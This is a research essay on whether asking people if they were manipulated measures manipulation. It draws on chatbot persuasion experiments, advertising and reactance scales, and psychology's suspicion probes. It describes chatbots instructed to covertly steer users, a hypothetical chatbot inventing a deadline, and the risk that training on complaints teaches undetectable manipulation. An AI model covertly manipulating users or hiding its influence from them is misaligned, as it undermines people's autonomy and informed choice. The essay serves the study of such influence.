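# Asking people whether they were manipulated: self-report as a measure of manipulation

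## What is measured when persuadees are asked

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) adopts a working definition of manipulation for Google DeepMind's tests of its own models: influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It distinguishes this from rational persuasion, which works through reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject if they don't hold up. Because this definition depends on how someone came to think what they think, one natural way to apply it is to ask the persuadee, the person whose beliefs, attitudes or choices the influence aimed to change.

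In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The chatbot had instructions to win them over to an assigned position using facts and evidence, without telling them its goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of two to six rounds. Among the third of the sample who received no warning, support rose by 12.6 points on average. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" from 1 to 7. The average across the whole sample was 2.80, well on the disagreeing side of the midpoint.

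The participants may have been right to give that rating, since the chatbot mostly gave them accurate information. But they may have missed something, since the chatbot hid its purpose, and this may have been part of why it worked. We cannot tell which from the rating alone, and the other things one might measure would help with different questions.

### Four measures

In coder judgment, trained people, crowd-workers or a language model, none of them the target of the message, mark where a transcript contains manipulative tactics such as guilt-tripping or false urgency. Coders assess the process, so they need no evidence that anybody changed their mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report no such coding. Coders looking for emotional tactics would probably have found few, because the chatbot was instructed to build a logical case and avoid emotional appeals. Coders working from a different definition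 might have flagged every conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them, which describes this chatbot fairly well, though philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. A coder's verdict therefore depends a good deal on the codebook, and a study that scores persuadees against coders relies on the codebook's assumptions.

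Attitude change is the difference a message makes to a measured attitude or belief. The best way to estimate it is to compare people who received the message with a control group who did not. The 12.6-point rise is weaker evidence because everyone in the experiment talked with the chatbot, including the "control" group, which only went without a disclosure. Some of the rise could come from people answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the researchers. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable because disclosures were assigned at random. But even a perfect estimate of attitude change would not show how people were persuaded, since a sound argument and a trick can move someone by the same amount.

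One can also check whether people ended up with accurate beliefs. Support for a policy is not true or false, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the chatbot's claims instead. A language model extracted 12,681 factual statements from the conversations, and a second one, with access to web search, scored each for truthfulness. Of these statements, 95.7% scored above the midpoint, which the researchers counted as accurate, so falsehoods probably did not produce most of the shift. But the scores cover only what the chatbot wrote, and participants may have believed something else by the end, since a one-sided selection of true statements can leave a person with a false picture of the whole.

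Finally, persuadees can be asked for their own verdict, which is the subject here. This includes perceived manipulation, meaning their rating of how far someone tried to manipulate them or succeeded, and whether they are content with having changed.

These four measures can give different results for a single case. Suppose a doctor quotes an inflated risk figure to frighten a patient into a vaccination that the patient needs. A coder who knew the true figure would mark the tactic. The patient's attitude has changed, and the new belief ("I should have this vaccine") is correct. The patient might be grateful or furious, and neither verdict would be a mistake about the facts.

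### Attempts, successes and what people notice

The statement in the British questionnaire says "tried to manipulate me", so agreeing with it means reporting an attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Someone who saw through the chatbot and was not persuaded could answer 7, while someone who was completely taken in could answer 1. The average answer is therefore not a reliable measure of how much manipulation succeeded.

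Manipulation succeeds only if the person changes because of the manipulative part of the message, not because of the good arguments beside it. The cause of a change is harder to establish than the change itself. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics separately from changes in belief and behaviour. They call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because a conversation may contain both manipulative tactics and good arguments, and either could have caused the change.

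Noticing that someone is trying to influence you is also different from knowing what effect they had. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did reasonably well at noticing, averaging 5.00 out of 7 when asked whether they had been aware, while chatting, that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They averaged 1.85 when asked whether they felt deceived, so most seem to have recognised the persuasion and not minded it much. But the published list has no item on how far the conversation moved their opinion, or which part of it did so. Participants could have given the same answers if they were right about the attempt but badly wrong about its effect.

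Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while designing an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbots. One interviewee, describing a conversation with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda, reported "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." A yes-or-no question about manipulation would have recorded that this person noticed it, but not that they couldn't have said what to guard against.

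Researchers sometimes infer whether people noticed an influence from their answers to other questions, which is riskier than asking directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated the likeability and convincingness of a chatbot set up to shift their moral judgments and of a control chatbot. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the paper concludes that participants were unaware of the influence. That may well be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. A person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it, and a study of 53 people could easily miss a modest difference.

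### Before disclosure, after it, and in advance

When researchers ask matters as much as what they ask. There are broadly three points at which a persuadee can give a verdict.

People are usually asked right after the influence, before anyone has explained it. The 2.80 rating comes mostly from answers of this sort, but a third of the sample had read about the chatbot's aims beforehand. The researchers' statistical model estimates a rating of 2.57 for a person who started out neutral on the policy and saw no disclosure. An answer at this stage can only draw on what the person noticed and what they count as manipulation.

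Researchers can also wait until the debriefing, when they tell participants what they had hidden and why, and then ask whether people regret the change or stand by it. This report calls standing by the change "post-debrief endorsement." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr debriefed everyone, explaining the experimental groups and repeating that the chatbot had instructions to persuade, but they list no question that followed. So we can't know from the experiment whether people whose support had risen would have wanted to keep their new opinion. Asking at that point would not have required participants to notice the influence themselves. But they would already have held the opinion it produced, and might have judged the influence by that opinion.

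The remaining option is to disclose the influence first and measure how people respond. Philosophers and researchers have both been drawn to some form of this publicity test, which asks whether an influence could be disclosed to its target and still work, or still be accepted. Before the chat, one group in the British experiment saw a card for at least ten seconds stating that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The card named the position it would argue for and quoted from the instructions, including the part about concealing the goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half the shift among people who saw no card. This result shows how groups respond to the argument when they know its purpose. It does not identify which individuals would have resisted had they known, because nobody went through the conversation both with and without the card.

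Disclosure can come during a conversation too. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw an interface that labelled the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives as they chatted. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the labels.

People who saw the British card rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative than people who had learned only that they were talking to an AI. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups and no information about which card a person had read. The conversations did differ, because people who knew the chatbot's purpose pushed back more often, but most of the difference in ratings probably came from what participants knew about the chatbot and not from anything it did differently. A low rating from uninformed people is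 therefore weak evidence that they would judge the influence acceptable if they knew more.

### Why ask at all

Despite these problems, the best reason to ask persuadees, rather than rely on coders and control groups, is that they know things a coder has to guess. Suppose a chatbot selling insurance mentions a user's sick father. For one user this is a relevant consideration they had been meaning to think about, while for another it plays on a fear unrelated to the policy. The transcript could be the same in both cases, because the difference lies in what each user cares about and accepts as a reason.

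There is also a moral argument for asking people whether they were manipulated. On most accounts, manipulation is objectionable because it interferes with a person's autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as undermining a person's ability to deliberate and to authorise their own decisions. It would be odd to judge whether someone had authorised a decision without asking them.

Both arguments support treating the persuadee as an authority on what they value and whether they endorse a change. They give much less support to the persuadee's account of what caused the change, because people can know what they care about without knowing which message influenced them.

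### Who needs the measure

AI developers want to know before release whether a model will manipulate its users. Akbulut and colleagues wrote their paper partly to explain the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. Coding a model's replies for tactics is relatively quick, but they found that how often a model used tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Trials with human participants measure that directly but cost far more, and theirs needed 10,101 people. Persuadees' ratings, if dependable, would be a cheaper measure that developers could keep collecting from users after release.

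Developers already train models partly on people's approval, and Smith and colleagues point out that such training can inadvertently reward agreeable or sycophantic answers. Ratings of manipulation would have the same weakness when they come from users who have not noticed any. If a developer trained a model to reduce users' complaints of manipulation, the model might learn to manipulate less, or it might learn to manipulate in ways users don't notice, and complaints would fall in either case.

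Regulators need a measure for a different purpose. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers only techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that argues for a tax policy with mostly accurate facts would very probably fall outside the ban.

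The first phrase in that quotation is a problem for any test based on awareness. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe subliminal techniques as able to influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects. We should expect people to answer "no, nobody manipulated me" when such a technique succeeds, so that answer can't show that the system didn't manipulate them. People can also notice the influence without knowing how it works, as Smith and colleagues' interviewee did. Asking whether anything felt suspicious would have covered only whether the interviewee noticed the push, not whether they understood it.

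A technique can be unlawful even when its target is aware of it. The European Commission's guidelines, drawing on a recital to the EU AI Act, extend the ban to cases where people know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist the effect. Under the guidelines, an informed decision also requires understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. A user who spots the attempt but wrongly believes themselves immune may therefore still be unable to make an informed decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union.

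Authorities have other evidence. The ban does not require intent, and the usual question is whether a technique is likely to impair an "average" individual in the group it targets, though authorities may look at particular people where the manipulation is highly personalised. The condition that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken is a causal claim, which a controlled comparison can test much better than an interview can. Persuadees' judgments matter most before authorities open a case, which they can do on their own initiative or after a complaint. The people affected have a right to complain, but those who never noticed the influence are unlikely to do so.

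## Questionnaires for perceived manipulation

When people do notice that someone is influencing them, researchers still have no agreed way to word questions about it. Dekker (2024) found no established measure of perceived manipulation and had to write one for *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Other researchers borrow items from work on advertising or health campaigns, where "manipulate" often appears in a scale built to measure something else.

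### The items

Margaret Campbell's 1995 scale, from advertising research, measures "inferences of manipulative intent", her term for a consumer's conclusion that an advertiser is trying to persuade by unfair or inappropriate means. People rate, among other things, whether the advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways they dislike, whether the ad's way of persuading seems acceptable, and whether the ad was fair. To get a high score, a viewer has to spot manipulation and object to it. Someone who recognises a sentimental ad as manipulative but enjoys it would score somewhere in the middle.

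Studies of health messages often use four items that Dillard and Shen published in 2005 to measure whether a message threatens people's sense of freedom. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, gives the wording. One item is "The message tried to manipulate me." The others say the message "threatened my freedom to choose", "tried to make a decision for me" or "tried to pressure me". Researchers average the four answers to predict reactance, the anger and counterarguing that follow when people feel their freedom is threatened. The manipulation item therefore makes up a quarter of the score, and the published average does not show how people answered it.

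Those averages tend to be low. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* used the four items on AI-generated anti-smoking messages and reports an average of 2.18 out of 5. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, a study of humorous appeals, reports 3.54 out of 7. *When Visual Communication Backfires* dropped the item about freedom to choose, partly to shorten the survey, and reports 2.34 out of 5 for campaign images. All three averages are below the midpoints of their scales, but we can't use them to rank the messages because the participants, materials and response scales differed.

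The Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content, published in 2018, are for advertising that resembles something else, such as a paid product review on a blog. They measure what people know and think about such content in general, though researchers can reword the items to fit a particular message. The 47 items are divided into nine parts. Some items are about tactics, such as whether brands influence people by "hiding the commercial purpose of showing the brand". Others are about whether seeing brands "influences me", or whether the practice is honest and acceptable. In one part, people look at three examples (one with no brand, one with a subtle placement and one with a prominent one) and say whether they saw any advertising. None of the nine parts is specifically about manipulation.

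In the British chatbot experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used one statement to measure perceived manipulation, which averaged 2.80 out of 7, and another to measure feeling deceived, which averaged 1.85. Answers about manipulation varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 1.22. In a separate set of questions, which reminded participants that the conversation had been campaign outreach, the statement "This campaign approach feels manipulative" averaged 3.19.

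The same people thus rated the campaign slightly worse than the chatbot. One possible reason is that at least 98% of participants in each group knew they had talked with an AI, and some may doubt that software can "try" to do anything. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) raises a related problem: if language models have no human-like intentions, we cannot use the speaker's intentions to decide whether a conversation with one was persuasion or manipulation. But the gap may only reflect the wording, since "feels manipulative" is a milder accusation than "tried to manipulate me".

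### Intent, tactics, effects and disapproval

These items ask about at least four different things.

| What the item is about | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "The message tried to manipulate me" | Dillard and Shen's items |
| Intent | "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy" | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Tactic | "I could tell which strategies my conversation partner was using" | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
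| Tactic | Brands try to influence me by "hiding the commercial purpose" | Persuasion Knowledge Scales |
| Effect on oneself | Seeing brands "influences me" | Persuasion Knowledge Scales |
| Effect on oneself | "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Moral disapproval | "This is an acceptable campaign approach" (reversed) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Moral disapproval | Whether the ad was fair (reversed) | Campbell's scale |

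Some items could go in more than one row. Most people use "manipulate" as a criticism, so "tried to manipulate me" both describes an intent and condemns it. The British participants agreed much more strongly that the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion (4.87) than that it tried to manipulate them (2.80). The two statements describe nearly the same attempt, so the criticism in the second probably explains much of the two-point difference.

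A score that averages items from different rows is hard to interpret, because someone who saw through a trick and resisted it could get the same average as someone who was taken in and later felt uneasy without knowing why.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Papers usually defend a multi-item scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the items go together. For a scale of k items,

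α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total is larger than that sum, and alpha moves towards 1. Researchers commonly treat values above about 0.7 or 0.8 as good.

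Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale for the acceptability of the campaign, for example, has three items: that the approach is acceptable, that it feels manipulative, and that campaigns should not operate this way. The last two are reverse-scored. The items' standard deviations are 1.59, 1.73 and 1.70, so their variances add up to 8.41. The averaged score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the total has a variance of (3 × 1.41)², or 17.89. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 8.41/17.89), or about 0.79, which matches the reported 0.80 apart from rounding.

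This alpha is decent, but it doesn't show what the three items measure. The researchers call the scale "campaign acceptability", but alpha would have been the same if they had reversed the scoring and called it "perceived manipulativeness".

A very high alpha can be a bad sign. The three items in *When Visual Communication Backfires* cover whether an image tried to manipulate, tried to pressure and tried to make a decision for the viewer, and they have an alpha of 0.924. If the items vary about equally, α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation, so r is about 0.8. People seem to have answered all three as roughly one question, "was this image pushing me?" That is fine for a study of reactance but a problem for a study of manipulation, because open pressure and hidden trickery should at least sometimes occur separately.

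*Competing with big business* reworded Dillard and Shen's items to ask what soft-drink and alcohol companies *will* do, for instance "try to manipulate my thoughts". Alpha was 0.95 for soft-drink companies and 0.96 for alcohol companies. The answers were more consistent with one another than those in the other studies, although they described expectations about an industry rather than a message people had received. Someone who distrusts drinks companies could agree with all four items without recalling any advertisement.

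Alpha can't be calculated for a single item, but researchers can estimate the item's reliability by asking the same people again later, provided that their memory of the message hasn't faded too much. During the development of the Persuasion Knowledge Scales, 293 people took the survey again after five weeks. The correlations between the two rounds were above 0.57 for every part except the recognition task, where it was 0.46, possibly because people had learned from seeing the examples once. Beliefs about advertising in general should be fairly stable, but a judgment about one conversation might change for good reasons, for instance because the person has thought it over.

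### What people count as manipulation

Even a reliable item will mislead researchers if their respondents understand "manipulate" differently. Muir and colleagues asked 164 British adults to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as handing over money. Participants rated 40 conversational techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). Presenting logical reasons averaged 1.92, and making threats averaged 6.60. The techniques closest to 4 included reminding a person of their commitments (4.06), treating them as if they already behaved in the desired way (3.94) and persistence (4.17). Making someone feel guilty averaged 4.49.

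A technique can average near 4 even when people disagree about whether it is manipulation. "Make a request" averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 2.23, the largest for any technique on this scale, so some participants must have considered it harmless persuasion and others close to coercion.

Where participants placed a technique between persuasion and coercion had almost no relation to how covert they thought it was (a correlation of −0.05), although many philosophers treat covertness as a mark of manipulation and Muir and colleagues expected participants to do the same. Ratings moved towards coercion as perceived harm rose (a correlation of 0.42). Participants thought being friendly and helpful hid the speaker's intentions best, with 5.06 out of 7 for covertness, but they put it on the persuasion side (2.96) and rated it the least harmful of all 40 techniques. Threats scored 1.71 for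 covertness. When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, two groups fitted best: one for persuasion, and one that combined manipulation with coercion. Ten techniques, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, fitted either group about equally well.

These participants seem to have understood manipulation more as harmful pressure than as hidden influence. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because the scale placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, and participants had dictionary definitions in front of them. They also knew from the start that the speaker wanted something from them. Marking friendliness as a covert technique on a list is much easier than recognizing it as one when a friendly person is talking to you.

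If British adults generally think this way, the low ratings for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot are unsurprising. Its main technique, presenting information or evidence, averaged 2.24 in Muir and colleagues' study, well on the persuasion side of the scale.

Dekker's results are broadly similar. She showed 100 Dutch respondents a fictitious campaign that used social norms to influence people's energy use. The survey measured four things that might lead people to perceive manipulation: that the campaign bypasses their reasoning, that it hides its aims, that it uses trickery, and that its makers are indifferent to giving people reasons. Indifference and bypassing reasoning predicted perceived manipulation. Trickery and hidden aims did not, though respondents often mentioned them when describing manipulation in their own words.

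So people may define manipulation in one way and apply the word in another. Or the campaign may have contained too little trickery for differences in perceived trickery to matter, which seems quite possible for a campaign about energy use. Dekker used a small, highly educated convenience sample and measured the bypassing of reason with only two items, so her study is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for drawing conclusions about the Dutch public.

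People also have views about particular tactics before they see a message. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* describes research by Kent Grayson and a colleague in which customers considered some marketing tactics inherently manipulative and others, such as citing a third-party ranking, legitimate and informative. A persuader who uses only tactics that people consider legitimate might therefore be rated low on manipulation even when using them to mislead, for example by citing the one ranking in which the product did well.

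### Testing whether a scale measures manipulation

The most obvious test of such a questionnaire is whether scores rise when manipulation is known to be present. The manipulation has to be easy enough to spot that nearly everyone notices it. If it is well hidden, a low score may accurately record what people perceived, and the experiment tests people's ability to notice manipulation more than it tests the questionnaire.

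The recognition task in the Persuasion Knowledge Scales comes closest to such a test, because its answers can be right or wrong. Of the 614 people in the main survey, 82% recognised the prominent placement, 62% recognised the subtle one, and 92% correctly saw no advertising in the examples without a brand. Those examples are useful because without them, someone who suspects everything would seem good at recognising advertising. But the task shows that people can recognise advertising, which is often not manipulative.

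Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's item passes a weaker version of the test. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions raised ratings, while a label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made almost no difference. Ratings therefore respond to relevant information and not just to any warning. However, the study varied only the disclosure, so we don't know whether ratings would rise if the chatbot used worse tactics. A good follow-up would keep the disclosure constant and vary the chatbot's behaviour, for example by having it invent deadlines or statistics and then making this clear to participants.

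An earlier experiment supports the idea that scores on such measures change when people are given information they lacked. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa, 2017) tested a "Sponsored" label on Facebook posts by a celebrity or a brand and found that it affected people's use of persuasion knowledge for only some of the posts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr take this to show that disclosure adds little when persuasive intent is already obvious.

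Dekker's measure gives a less encouraging result. People rated campaigns that offered no reasons for their goal as more indifferent and more covert, but not as more manipulative. This is odd, because indifference was one of the two things that predicted perceived manipulation in the same data. Plausibly, people with a poor opinion of the campaign rated it as both indifferent and manipulative, without one rating causing the other. Leaving out reasons also may not be manipulative, in which case this result doesn't show a flaw in the measure.

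That explanation also bears on whether a scale can separate manipulation from dislike, distrust and disagreement, which needs testing too. Existing instruments do this rather badly. In the Persuasion Knowledge Scales, the parts for scepticism, moral disapproval and dislike correlated so strongly that the developers treat them as aspects of one overall evaluation. The parts about knowledge (who pays for a placement, for instance) were much more independent of each other. People seem to distinguish between facts about persuasion more readily than between their criticisms of it.

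Dillard and Shen's items have a similar problem. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* found that the four items form a single dimension, as a measure of threatened freedom should, but this means the manipulation item can add little that the other three don't already measure. Campbell's scale mentions liking and fairness in its items, so it can't fully separate either from manipulation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's single item has mixed results. When participants learned about the instructions, their manipulation ratings rose but their anger did not rise significantly, which suggests that the item measures more than irritation. But people who had opposed the policy beforehand gave higher ratings, so the item is not independent of disagreement. Dekker's survey also asked about distrust of the source and dislike of the campaign because she expected these attitudes to affect people's answers, and other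 researchers could easily do the same.

Finally, a scale should mean the same thing to different groups. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. They model a person's answer to an item as

answer = τ + λ × η + error

where η is how much manipulation the person perceives, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, and τ is how readily people agree with the item regardless. If τ or λ differs between groups, two people who perceive the same amount of manipulation will give different answers, and a difference between the groups' averages may have nothing to do with perception. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, for example, compares people on the political left and right. If one side uses "manipulate" more freely, it will score higher even if both sides perceived the same thing. The study chose its three items because of good factor loadings in earlier research, but that settles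 the matter only if the loadings and the baselines hold within each group.

Most parts of the Persuasion Knowledge Scales gave similar results when tested on video games, television programmes and blogs. Testing them across social groups was left to later research. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* (2024) set out to identify subgroups with different levels of persuasion knowledge, a comparison that needs such testing.

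People's ratings of manipulation may partly reflect their personality rather than what they noticed. Muir and colleagues found that the participants who scored highest on a personality measure of reactance rated the same 40 techniques as more harmful, more effective and more covert than those who scored lowest did. But the groups were small (21 and 16 people), the differences were modest, and reactance-prone people may really perceive more. To find out, researchers would need several items about manipulation itself. With only one item, they cannot estimate τ separately from η, so we cannot know from the single statement in the British experiment whether two people who both answered 3 had noticed the same thing.

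## Suspicion probes and funnel debriefing

Asking people whether a chatbot tried to manipulate them suggests that it might have. Someone who noticed nothing may think back over the conversation, find a remark that fits and say yes. Experimental psychologists have long had this problem, because many of their studies deceive participants and the results are only useful if the deception worked. Their usual solution is a suspicion probe, a question they ask before the debriefing to find out whether a participant noticed the influence or guessed the study's purpose.

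In a survey of 77 social psychologists who had run studies involving deception, all but two used some kind of probe, though people who use probes were probably more likely to reply. Thirteen percent asked only what participants thought the study was about. More than half used a funnel debriefing, which begins with questions that give nothing away and gradually becomes more specific.

### How a funnel debriefing works

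Funnels are common in research on priming, where researchers test whether a word or picture affects people's later behaviour without their realising it. *The Mind in the Middle* (2014), by Bargh and Chartrand, is a practical guide to such research. *Priming effect* describes a well-known experiment in which students at New York University unscrambled sentences in what they thought was a test of language proficiency. Some students' sentences contained words associated with old age.

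In a funnel debriefing for this kind of study, the experimenter first asks what the study was about. A student who answers "language" has accepted the cover story, or at least isn't disputing it. The experimenter next asks whether the parts of the study seemed related, and whether anything in one part influenced what the student did in another. The last questions are about the words themselves and then the theme of old age.

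A version for a chatbot study could follow the same order. Suppose a chatbot helps people choose an electricity tariff, and has instructions to steer them to one supplier by falsely claiming that its offer ends that night. Participants could answer these questions in their own words, without being able to go back and change an answer:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the conversation seem odd or surprising?
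3. Did anything in the study influence which tariff you chose? If so, what?
4. Did the chatbot seem to favour one tariff? Which one, and when did you first think so?
5. Did anything in the conversation make you decide faster than you otherwise would have?
6. The chatbot told some people that an offer was about to end. Did it tell you that, and did you believe it?

The first two questions contain no hint. The third hints at a possible influence but not its source. The fourth reveals that the chatbot may have had a preference, but the researcher can check the answer because the participant has to name the tariff. By the sixth, the participant knows the tactic, so a "yes" shows only that they remember the claim about the deadline. The researcher records the first question at which each person mentions being steered. People whose chatbot had no hidden instructions should answer the same questions,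 to show how often participants report steering that didn't happen.

People can be unaware of the stimulus, their own response, or the connection between the two, so it matters which kind of awareness an answer shows. A participant in the tariff study might remember the deadline, know that they chose quickly, and still believe that the deadline did not affect their speed. *Behavioral Priming*, which reports an attempt to replicate the old-age experiment, notes that the original funnel classed only one of 19 participants as aware, but that it is unclear what the others were unaware of.

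Researchers also have to decide which answers count as suspicious. For *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, four raters scored interview answers as not suspicious, potentially suspicious or highly suspicious, and the majority decided. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, a study of how feelings of care and power affect economic decisions, used two exclusion rules. One removed participants who understood how an activity was supposed to affect them ("The puppies made me nicer"). A stricter rule removed those who thought it might have affected them in some other way ("the puppies made me happy"). Neither rule changed the results, and other researchers could easily run the same check.

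### Missed, suggested and forgotten awareness

Early questions miss people who noticed something. Someone asked "What was this study about?" may have found a chatbot pushy but have no theory of the experiment, or may think the pushiness isn't worth mentioning. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 41 participants chose between images and were sometimes shown the image they had rejected as if they had picked it. Ten never reported a switch during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment. One had been audibly surprised, then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

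Late questions have the opposite problem, because they can create the awareness they are supposed to measure. *People solve rebuses unwittingly* includes the funnel questions from an experiment in which pairs of pictures formed hidden word plays. The third question tells participants about the word plays and asks for an example. Anyone who gives a correct example must then say whether they understood the principle during the task or afterwards. This follow-up is sensible, but it relies on people remembering when they realised something the experimenter has just told them.

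*To Intervene or Not to Intervene* separates prompted from unprompted answers. Participants attended a staged party that included signs of sexual assault. Interviewers first asked general questions about the experience. If a participant did not mention the signs, the interviewer said that others had raised concerns about behaviour in the room and asked whether the participant had noticed it. A "yes" at that point could reflect a real memory or a wish not to seem oblivious.

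It isn't clear how much hindsight inflates reports of suspicion. All 41 participants in the choice-blindness study claimed after the debriefing that they had noticed the switches, and their unanimity makes the claim hard to trust. But the preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested the idea more directly, and its title states the result.

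Forgetting is harder to deal with. A person might be briefly suspicious in the second minute of a chat and forget it by the end, especially if the chatbot then gives a reassuring answer. Researchers could let participants press a button whenever something seems wrong, but giving them the button would lead them to expect something wrong.

### Participants who know and don't say

People also conceal what they know. During one group experiment, seven students compared their test feedback while the experimenter was out of the room and worked out that it was false. None of them said so when the experimenter returned, and none admitted it in the interview afterwards. The researchers found out because an eighth "participant" was a graduate student who knew about the deception.

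*The good-subject effect* (Nichols and Maner, 2008) tested this. Before the experiment began, a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) told 100 participants its supposed hypothesis. Participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed it (the "good-subject effect"), depending partly on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. At the end, none of them admitted to having known the hypothesis.

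A participant who realises that a chatbot is supposed to change their mind may move their rating to oblige the experimenter, then say they noticed nothing. For studies of manipulation, this combination is worse than either behaviour alone, because the data would look exactly like successful covert influence.

Later experiments tried to find out what makes people confess. In the first, a confederate told 313 of 624 psychology students that the researchers would give them fake test results to manipulate their mood. The other 311 received no such warning. Raters later scored the students' answers to a suspicion probe from 1 (no awareness) to 5 (complete awareness), and the average across all students was only 1.78. The researchers also varied how they asked:

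| What differed | Increase in awareness score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The student had been told about the deception | 0.24 |
| The student answered on a computer, not to an experimenter | 0.28 |
| The researchers offered a $5 gift certificate for naming the study's purpose | 0.27 |

How students were asked therefore affected their scores about as much as whether they had been told the secret. Scores rose to 2.32 after the debriefing, including among students who had received no warning. Some may have felt free to speak, and others may have wanted to look less gullible.

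A second experiment, with 139 students, used a stronger appeal to scientific integrity and had everyone answer alone at a computer for at least five minutes. The average score rose to 2.99, but only 36 of the 69 students who knew about the deception scored 4 or 5. Offering extra course credit for naming the purpose raised awareness scores but made students less likely to admit that somebody had told them. Rewards may also encourage better guesses.

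When the researchers asked another 456 students to imagine such situations, 44% said that worry about ruining the study would influence whether they spoke up, 39% said this about losing credit or payment, and 26% about looking like a fool. Paid participants in an online chatbot study could easily worry about payment too, but an ordinary user reporting a chatbot to its developer would have no reason to worry about ruining a study. These experiments may also exaggerate concealment, because participants had a confederate to protect, unlike people who become suspicious on their own.

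Participants may be too polite to say they doubted a cover story. To get around this, some researchers give participants a false purpose, later admit the deception, and ask what the real purpose was. Participants then have less reason to protect the cover story, but their answers may still be guesses.

Suspicion probes can still be useful, but a participant's "no" is much weaker evidence than researchers often assume. The Association for Psychological Science notes that nobody has experimentally verified the probes despite decades of use, so it is unclear whether they measure suspicion reliably.

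### What a good measure of awareness needs

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) is a sceptical review of claims that people's decisions have causes they are unaware of. It gives four criteria for measuring awareness.

They call a measure reliable if its answers do not depend on things that have no effect on the behaviour being studied, such as a wish to please the experimenter. This is broader than getting the same answer twice. The probe in the gift-certificate experiment fails this test because a small payment changed what people reported about a study they had already finished.

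Relevance means asking only about information that affected the behaviour. If someone chose the tariff because of a misleading price comparison and paid no attention to the deadline, their failure to mention the deadline would not show that they were influenced without knowing it. Newell and Shanks also warn against asking about remote causes. A person who orders spinach because they believe it is healthy can report that belief correctly without remembering that it came from their mother.

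Immediacy means asking during the behaviour, if this doesn't alter it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Sensitivity means giving people the best chance of retrieving what they know, for instance by providing the same cues that were present at the time. Researchers can easily do this in a chatbot study by showing participants the transcript.

Newell and Shanks think careful researchers can meet these criteria, and this seems right for many laboratory tasks. Manipulation is a harder case because a participant who rereads a transcript may spot a trick they missed the first time. A procedure that helps people remember their suspicions can therefore also give them new ones.

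### Picking out the "unaware" afterwards

Researchers often use a probe to exclude participants who seem to have noticed the influence, then check whether it affected the rest. An effect in the remaining participants does not prove influence without awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows that the same result can appear when no such influence exists.

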